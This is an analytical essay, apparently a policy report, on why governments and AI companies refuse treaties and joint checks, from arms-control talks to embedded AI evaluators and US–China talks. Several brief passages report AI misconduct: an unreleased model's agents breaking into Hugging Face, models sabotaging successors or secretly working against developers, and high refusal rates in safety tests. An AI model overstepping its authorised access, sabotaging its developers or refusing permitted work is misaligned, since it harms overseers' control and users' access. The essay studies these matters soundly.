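Other governments might have stopped the protocol anyway. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities of pathogens that would have protected an illegal weapons programme. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. In May, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to an older draft in which these disputes were still open. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until that February, so he had an interest in blaming other governments too.

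But public support for the text may have been weaker than it looked. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations had endorsed the text to score "cheap points" because they expected Washington to reject it. When several governments want a deal to fail, each would prefer another to take the blame, so one government's open refusal can hide the opposition of others. The United States did stop the negotiations, but if Ward is right, they would probably have failed later anyway.

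### The fissile material treaty

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and works by consensus. For decades it has failed to negotiate a treaty banning the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. In March 2012, Pakistan blocked a programme of work that would have included preliminary discussion of the treaty. According to Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again*, Pakistan had by then been the only country preventing negotiations for several years.

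Pakistan's stated reason is that the treaty would preserve India's advantage. *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) quotes Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, objecting to a ban on future production that ignored existing stocks, of which India had more. He also complained that the United States and other suppliers had lifted restrictions on nuclear trade with India but kept them for Pakistan.

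A ban on production could favour one side. Suppose India has 100 units of material and makes 5 a year, while Pakistan has 60 and makes 10. Pakistan would catch up in eight years, but a ban signed today would fix the gap at 40 units. Pakistan might refuse because it fears permanent inferiority, or because it is buying time to build a bigger arsenal. Either motive would lead it to refuse now, but its behaviour should differ once it has caught up, or if the treaty covers existing stocks. It should then negotiate if it feared inferiority, and find another objection if it simply wanted more weapons.

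Critics answered in 2010 that starting talks could not hurt anyone. According to a summary by UN Geneva (2010), the UN official Sergei Ordzhonikidze found it hard to see how merely adopting a programme of work could threaten a country's security, and India said the Conference was no place for regional disputes. Pakistan would have kept its veto over the finished treaty. But a government that accepts talks on future production alone is then in a weaker position to argue for including existing stocks, and it would lose more goodwill by refusing at the end, after years of work, than by refusing at the start.

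Pakistan also denies responsibility for the deadlock. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported Akram's argument that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament either, or on promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. That is a fair point about the Conference as a whole, where governments protect different interests, but Pakistan was blocking this treaty. In 2025 Pakistan was still calling a ban on production alone "cost-free for its proponents".

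Pakistan's refusal has kept negotiations from starting in the Conference, so there is no finished text with inspections to accept or reject. The mandate, agreed in 1995, called for a treaty that could be effectively verified. Pakistan has objected to what the treaty would limit, and better inspections would not resolve that objection.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. In December 2021 a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking the negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which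 attracted little support.

In 2023 the members gave an expert group the narrower task of agreeing on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group finished in September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chairman, Robert in den Bosch, described the elements at a preparatory meeting, transcribed by the United Nations as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a definition of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk and establish responsibility. He mentioned no inspections or other means for one state to check another. So the dispute is about rules, and verification has hardly come up, perhaps because drones are among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe found hardest to inspect.

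Negotiators had already weakened the text to reach consensus. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). A government with a veto can often get what it wants through such demands, without using the veto.

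The convention's members met again from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report. After talking through the last night, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

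Russia had given its reasons in September, when its delegate said that existing international law already covered these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), offers a simpler explanation that could also be true: Russia, like the United States and other leading developers, wants a freer hand to build them.

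It is less clear which states besides Russia would have blocked a treaty. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relayed a *Guardian* account in which Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day. In that account, the United States hesitated over a binding treaty but looked for a compromise, while Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among those that preferred a non-binding text. Khaama Press lists the United States and Israel as opponents alongside Russia. As in 2001, one government's open refusal meant the others did not have to say how far they would go.

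Russia stopped the members from opening treaty negotiations in this forum. It has no such power elsewhere, and in October 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, had supported a call for negotiations. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and a government with a veto in one forum has an obvious interest in keeping the subject there.

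### Refusals that stopped nobody

Several recent American refusals to join international AI governance efforts had much less effect on other countries. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but about 60 countries signed it, including China. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security.

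That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, over American objections.

The same month, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on military AI. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome, although at least one of them had endorsed each earlier text. RSIS counted 40 signatories, compared with more than 60 in 2024. The list that Spain's foreign ministry later published in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

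These two refusals did not formally block anything, and they may not have been the only reason fewer countries signed. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A powerful country can discourage others this way without a veto, and some countries may gain less from signing when the strongest military powers stay out.

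The Paris and A Coruña texts were voluntary and gave nobody a right to inspect anything, and the UN panel only assesses research. A government's refusal to support them is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to verification. Kratsios's objection to central control would apply to a global inspectorate, but it wouldn't rule out two governments checking each other's data centres.

### Ways round a blocker

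The simplest way around a veto is to negotiate in another forum. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Human Rights Watch has suggested the same for autonomous weapons. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 66 members of the convention.

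The drawback is that the blockers stay outside. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier treaties. Those treaties were still useful because each member's restraint does some good by itself. A landmine that one country destroys can't injure anyone, whatever Russia does with its own. In the compute example, however, a treaty without A would cover 60 per cent of compute and achieve nothing. Pakistan has similarly argued that nuclear disarmament initiatives that leave out the major stakeholders are unlikely to succeed.

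Governments can also sign a treaty that takes effect only after enough others have joined. Early members then don't have to restrain themselves alone, and the treaty can still take effect after some refusals. But a refusal can leave another country able to block the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions joined. The United States, with about 36 per cent, refused in 2001. The remaining countries had 64 per cent, so the treaty could no longer take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified it in 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

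A threshold that names countries is riskier still. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The United States and China are among those that have never ratified it, and the treaty has never entered into force. An AI treaty with a threshold based on compute shares would be more flexible, but its members would need a trustworthy count of everyone's chips to know whether it had taken effect.

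A coalition of willing parties can limit its own AI work without waiting for anyone else, but its members then bear the burden while outsiders catch up, which is the danger Finke describes. They could try to make the blocker less important by changing the shares of compute. In the example, the four parties other than A hold 60 units to A's 40. To reach 80 per cent, they would have to build up to 160 units, which would work against the aim of limiting AI. Alternatively, they could stop supplying A and wait for its compute to shrink from 40 units to 15. That might work if E makes the part that every chip needs, but A would probably treat the embargo as an attack and try to make the part itself.

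The others can also win the blocker over with concessions, as happened with Russia over Kyoto, or weaken the text until the blocker no longer objects. Concessions may encourage the next government to hold out too, while weakening the text can leave an agreement with no useful restraint. Weakening the text is a particular problem for verification, because inspections are likely to be what a reluctant government most wants removed.

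### What a veto protects

The best defence of blocking is that the other parties may have written the terms to keep the blocker weaker than they are. Suppose A, B and C agree to freeze compute at its current level. Together they hold 80 per cent of it, so the limit works without D, which has 12 per cent and had expected to double its share. Under a consensus rule, D could block the treaty until it gave D room to grow.

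Treaties don't bind countries that haven't joined them, so D could stay out, but that protects D only if it can withstand what the members do next. A, B and C might threaten its new data centres or refuse to sell it chips. A veto over the treaty protects D earlier, while the terms are still open.

This defence is much stronger for some refusals than for others. Pakistan has said that a treaty that also covers existing stocks would meet its objection. India and the established nuclear powers may never accept that, so the condition may be impossible to meet, but it does address the inequality that Pakistan complains about. In 2001 the United States had more biodefence work to expose than anyone else, so its objection was partly about unequal burdens, though it rejected every possible amendment. Russia's case is the weakest of the three. In September it asked for no change that would make binding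 rules on autonomous weapons fairer to it, because it said that no new rules were needed.

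## Why rival AI companies refuse joint checks

A joint check is one that several competitors accept on similar terms. The leading AI developers have accepted a few, but they have also turned some down, narrowed others after promising them, and made some of their own restraint depend on what competitors do. Joint checks should still be easier to arrange between companies than between governments, because no company can veto what its competitors agree to, and courts and regulators can compel companies in ways that nobody can compel the United States or China.

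### What the law makes easier and harder

A company can sue an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement and then passes its secrets to a competitor, whereas a government that discovers spies among foreign inspectors can only expel them. A regulator can also impose the same check on every company in its jurisdiction, so none of them has to trust the others to comply.

Courts can only partly protect trade secrets. A company may wait years for damages, and no judge can make a competitor forget how a model was trained. Apart from its chips, trade secrets are most of what an AI developer owns. Researchers often change employers, and California generally doesn't let companies forbid them from joining a competitor. A company with a lead of a few months could lose much of it through one careless report from a joint check.

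Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by two AI companies to hold back their next models for six months could easily count as one. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' society that barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Agreements about technology can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the rules required.

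Competition law still allows companies to hire outside evaluators separately, work on common technical standards and, in the United States, jointly ask the government for a law that would restrain them all. That makes competition law a much better reason for refusing a joint pause than for refusing an auditor. It matters for checks mainly when they would reveal companies' release dates, prices or computing plans to competitors.

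### When a check raises profits but narrows a lead

Suppose three companies would all earn more under a joint check because customers would trust their products more. The least trusted companies would gain the most. Whichever company is ahead at the end of the year would also gain, say, 20 from cheaper capital, better recruits and customers who want to buy from the leader.

| Company | Profit without check | Profit with check | Chance of prize without check | Chance of prize with check | Change in expected value |
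|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 60% | 50% | −1 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 30% | 35% | +3 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 10% | 15% | +4 |

The check would raise company A's profit by 1 but lower its chance of winning the prize, worth 20, by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 2. A therefore refuses, though it would accept if the prize were worth less than 10. A acts as if it were subtracting part of B's gain from its own, but it doesn't have to dislike B or fear an attack. B's gain matters to A because investors and recruits reward higher-ranked companies.

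B and C gain 7 between them, so they could easily compensate A. That would be ordinary bargaining between governments, but if companies paid the market leader to accept a common rule, it could look like a cartel, and their lawyers would probably advise against it.

Competition for rank can also lead a company to want more checks, if customers and recruits reward whichever company looks safest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". This is his own account, and the effect is hard to measure. The approach works only for practices that outsiders can see and care about. He also admits that it works best for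 the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Testing each other's public models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, such as planning attacks on sporting events. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests for false statements, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini did.

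Each company published some results that made its competitor look good, so neither used the exercise simply as advertising. But the terms kept the risk low. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, through the same interface outside developers use, with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic could not run tests that needed the models' private reasoning, and the two companies exchanged results before publishing. A competitor therefore learned little beyond what a determined customer could have found out. Neither company promised to change anything in response.

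Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were poor when they published safety evaluations of each other's models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of the tools' terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Companies that distrust each other can evidently still exchange checks if the checks expose very little.

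Tests of finished models also miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the finished model. To check these things, an outsider needs access to what companies most want to keep from each other.

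A shared third party can ease that problem. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. This went much further than the 2025 exchange, since the four competitors showed METR models that they had not shown each other.

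### Refusing a check and refusing to go first

A company that turns down a check may object to the check itself or only to accepting it before its competitors do. Suppose a thorough outside check is worth 2 to each of two companies if both accept it, and −1 to a company that accepts alone, because the work slows it down while its competitor carries on. If neither accepts, both get zero. Proposing that both sign on the same day would distinguish the two objections, because a company that objects only to going first would agree.

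Going first can still make sense if the competitor is likely enough to follow. If a company gains 2 when the competitor follows and loses 1 when it doesn't, and the chance of following is q, then going first is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, which is positive when q is above one third. A company can raise q by making its first step public, because refusing to match it would then make the competitor look bad to staff and customers.

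Anthropic used to pledge in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The response windows described earlier give some justification for this refusal to hold back alone, since a company with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken. But the condition does the most harm when companies are level, which is also when the danger is greatest. If two level companies both follow such a policy, neither has a significant lead, so both carry on, even if each would gladly pause with the other. Outsiders would also have to judge what lead is "significant" using information that the companies keep secret.

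The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave companies a chance to accept similar duties together. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, including the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

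OpenAI and Mistral had already said they would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when Meta refused, so Meta wouldn't have been the first to commit. Meta still had to comply with the EU AI Act, so its refusal is stronger evidence that it disliked the code's terms than that it would never accept inspection. It joined METR's assessment the following year.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

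In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills when the model's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident increased the pressure for checks inside companies. Employees of AI companies published a letter that month called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the phrase for a three-step proposal:

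1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He wasn't proposing that companies stop training models.

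Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, a check, and called on governments to require it of the others. It made no such commitment to the second step, a slowdown. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. But competition law only partly explains Anthropic's position, since it doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. The other reason is fear of being overtaken. In November Amodei repeated that he considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

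Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same employee-like access. Musk answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down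 together and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

Altman's reply came the closest of these to a promise that outsiders could later hold a company to. Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little while nobody has proposed a date or a number.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of checking that each company should have:

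- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Executives from Microsoft, Palantir and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. This is weak evidence that they refused, since Palantir and AMD, for example, are not among the main developers of frontier models.

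All six signed the accord together, so nobody had to go first. The accord also avoids the problem with competition law, because each company promises to control its own models, not to slow down. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's opening statement that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg, who had resisted a collective slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step.

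The signatories agreed to fairly loose terms. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. One company could let its auditor read everything while another allowed only a short visit, and both would comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

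The signatories were still setting deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, according to the White House, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Each would also announce by then a process for controls to stop its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. Two months after the signing, the accord had mostly produced deadlines rather than checks, although two of the companies had already let outside evaluators in.

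### How much the evaluators can see

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified.

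Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. This concern has little to do with safety. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details when the need is strong enough. METR also keeps its evaluation team separate from its staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

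Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less freedom than METR, which is in the third. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

These terms followed hard negotiation. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that to judge a risk, an evaluator can need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property. This is a commercial example of the transparency–security trade-off. Anthropic had already publicly promised the check, so the remaining negotiation was over how much the evaluators could see and publish.

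OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. That access appears narrower than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

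*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators. Apollo's six people have four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run, though it had proposed a broad survey. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of evaluators in Amodei's plan.

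OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. This explanation is plausible for a pilot, and assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

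Fear of going first can't explain OpenAI's narrower terms, because Anthropic had gone first a month earlier. The need to protect secrets explains some of them. Limits on employee conversations may also protect OpenAI from embarrassment and lawsuits. California sued the company that same week, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to worry about what an assessor writes down, even if no competitor reads it. A government that breaks an arms treaty, by contrast, rarely has to defend itself in its rival's courts.

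In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Two months later, Apollo accepted OpenAI's pilot anyway. An evaluator that insists on full access may get none, but accepting less lets the company claim that it has kept its promise.

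### Do leading companies want rules that burden smaller ones?

Some critics suspect that companies like Anthropic support mandatory checks because smaller competitors can't afford them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and leave the established ones in charge. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A $10 million annual audit would cost a company with $500 million in sales 2 per cent of its revenue, and a company with $50 billion in sales 0.02 per cent.

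Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported rules that exempt small companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that he points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose duties depend on annual revenue of $500 million or more. It adds that startups dispute whether the exemption spares them. They could still bear some of the cost if, for instance, large customers came to expect the same audits from every supplier. Even so, a company that mainly wanted to crush startups would have little reason to support such a threshold.

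The threshold is less reassuring to companies just behind the leaders, which are large enough to be covered. They might also lose more from a limit on pace than from an audit. In the earlier example, suppose a speed limit costs A 1 in profit but raises its chance of staying first from 60 to 70 per cent. Because the prize is worth 20, the better odds are worth 2 to A, more than the profit it loses, so it supports the limit. This is the more serious version of the charge, and it applies much more to Amodei's second step than to his first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

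Anthropic's defenders answer that it held this position before it had a lead to protect. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha writes that Amodei made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. The record supports this. Amodei (2023) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators, and he recommended a system of testing and auditing. His consistency is good evidence that he didn't invent the argument to protect a lead. It is weaker evidence that he didn't want to keep out startups, because Anthropic was already far larger than most of them in 2023. Anthropic could also sincerely believe in a rule that benefits it.

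The American Conservative's other complaint is that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It says METR's funders include an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, the Accenture contract is harder to defend, because Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture's AI business will also do other work for Anthropic, so the money may not all be for evaluation, but a large contract could discourage harsh findings whatever work it covers.

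### Lobbying and laws that remove the choice

Companies have often opposed laws that would have made audits compulsory. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the risks of these models. Anthropic asked for changes and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which followed in 2025, required companies to publish their safety plans but not to hire an auditor.

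The argument for federal rules is reasonable, since 50 different audit systems would be wasteful, but it is less convincing if the same companies also resist a federal requirement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may submit models for government review 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the voluntary version, according to Fortune (2026). Welcoming a weaker order doesn't prove that a company lobbied against a stronger one, and Anthropic was asking for more that same month. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules, which The Decoder summarises as mandatory outside tests for four kinds of risk, with an agency that could block an unsafe model.

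In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government would share the details of its voluntary review with only a select group of companies. Competitors in that group can at least see that they face the same test, but customers and smaller developers can't judge whether passing it means anything.

Companies also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Leading the Future's backers presumably expect regulation to burden them, since a company would be unlikely to pay to stop rules that it expected to hurt its competitors more than itself.

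States have begun to make this decision for companies, through Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors. If every large developer has to accept an audit, no company has to go first or risk falling behind by complying. A registry addresses the risk that companies will pick lenient evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own. Neither measure settles how much an auditor may read or publish, so companies would still argue about secrets, but with regulators instead of evaluators.

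The EU can go further, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access to it, and fine a company that refuses. Meta could decline to sign the code of practice, but it can't refuse an evaluation and keep selling its most capable models in Europe. Company A in the example would lose from such a check and would probably lobby against it, but the Commission wouldn't need its consent.

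## United States–China talks on AI: what was refused and which motive fits

No regulator can make the United States or China accept a check on its AI, so any limit on both has to come from talks between them. They have held such talks on and off since 2023. As far as the public record shows, neither government has ever offered the other inspections of its data centres or models, so neither has had such an offer to refuse. Evidence about their motives has to come from the smaller things they refused or accepted.

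### What each motive predicts

Governments often don't disclose their real reasons for refusing. But different reasons should lead them to refuse different things and change their minds in different circumstances.

| Motive | What the government would refuse | What would change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | A deal that gives its rival more | A larger share for itself or a smaller one for its rival |
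| Hope of a decisive lead | Any limit that slows it down, even an equal one | Evidence that the lead won't last or that winning is too dangerous |
| Fear of exposure | Visits to its data centres and access to its models | Observation from outside, or checks that shield its secrets |
| Fear of breakout | Limits that its rival could break unnoticed | Faster detection |
| Spite | Even a harmless benefit to its rival | Nothing that its rival could offer |
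| Reputation | Concessions that others can see | Private talks, or a way for both sides to move together |
| Domestic opposition | A deal that its legislature or supporters would reject | A shift in opinion at home, or concessions to the opponents |

These predictions assume the government thinks an agreement has value. If it doubts the danger, it has no reason to give anything up for protection. It would find talks about the danger pointless and try to discuss something else, though an alarming incident might make it more interested.

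### From Woodside to Lima

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, in what the Los Angeles Times describes as the two countries' first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency hotline for AI, and the leaders told their diplomats to pursue it.

The diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the rules that keep advanced American chips from Chinese buyers. The United States had introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. From Beijing's point of view, the United States wanted to discuss the safety of frontier AI while trying to stop China from building it.

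Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said that they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. These explanations differ, because an official could think a limit would achieve nothing without suspecting that it would harm China. Officials with either view might prefer to talk about chips.

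China may have raised export controls to rebalance the deal. If a limit on frontier AI would have preserved the American lead, better chips were an obvious thing to ask for in return. But China would have wanted the chips anyway, so its complaint doesn't show that it would have accepted a limit in exchange for them. The newspaper's account mentions no such offer from either side, and no American proposal for inspections. China refused to discuss a subject in Geneva, which is less than refusing verification. The account also names only American officials, and the Chinese delegates might remember the meeting differently.

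Biden and Xi had more success in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It also showed that Chinese officials didn't treat every limit Americans proposed as a trap, at least when the limit applied equally to both countries and probably required neither to give up much.

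The Lima statement gave neither government a way to check the other. To verify compliance, inspectors would have had to see how each country's nuclear command works, one of the things governments guard most closely. The two leaders could agree because they relied on each other's word, or on each country's own interest in keeping a machine from starting a nuclear war.

### The two governments change places

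Washington was the next to refuse. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it took a much more hands-off view of AI and didn't seem particularly interested.

Its attitude began to change in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led them to explore reviving the emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

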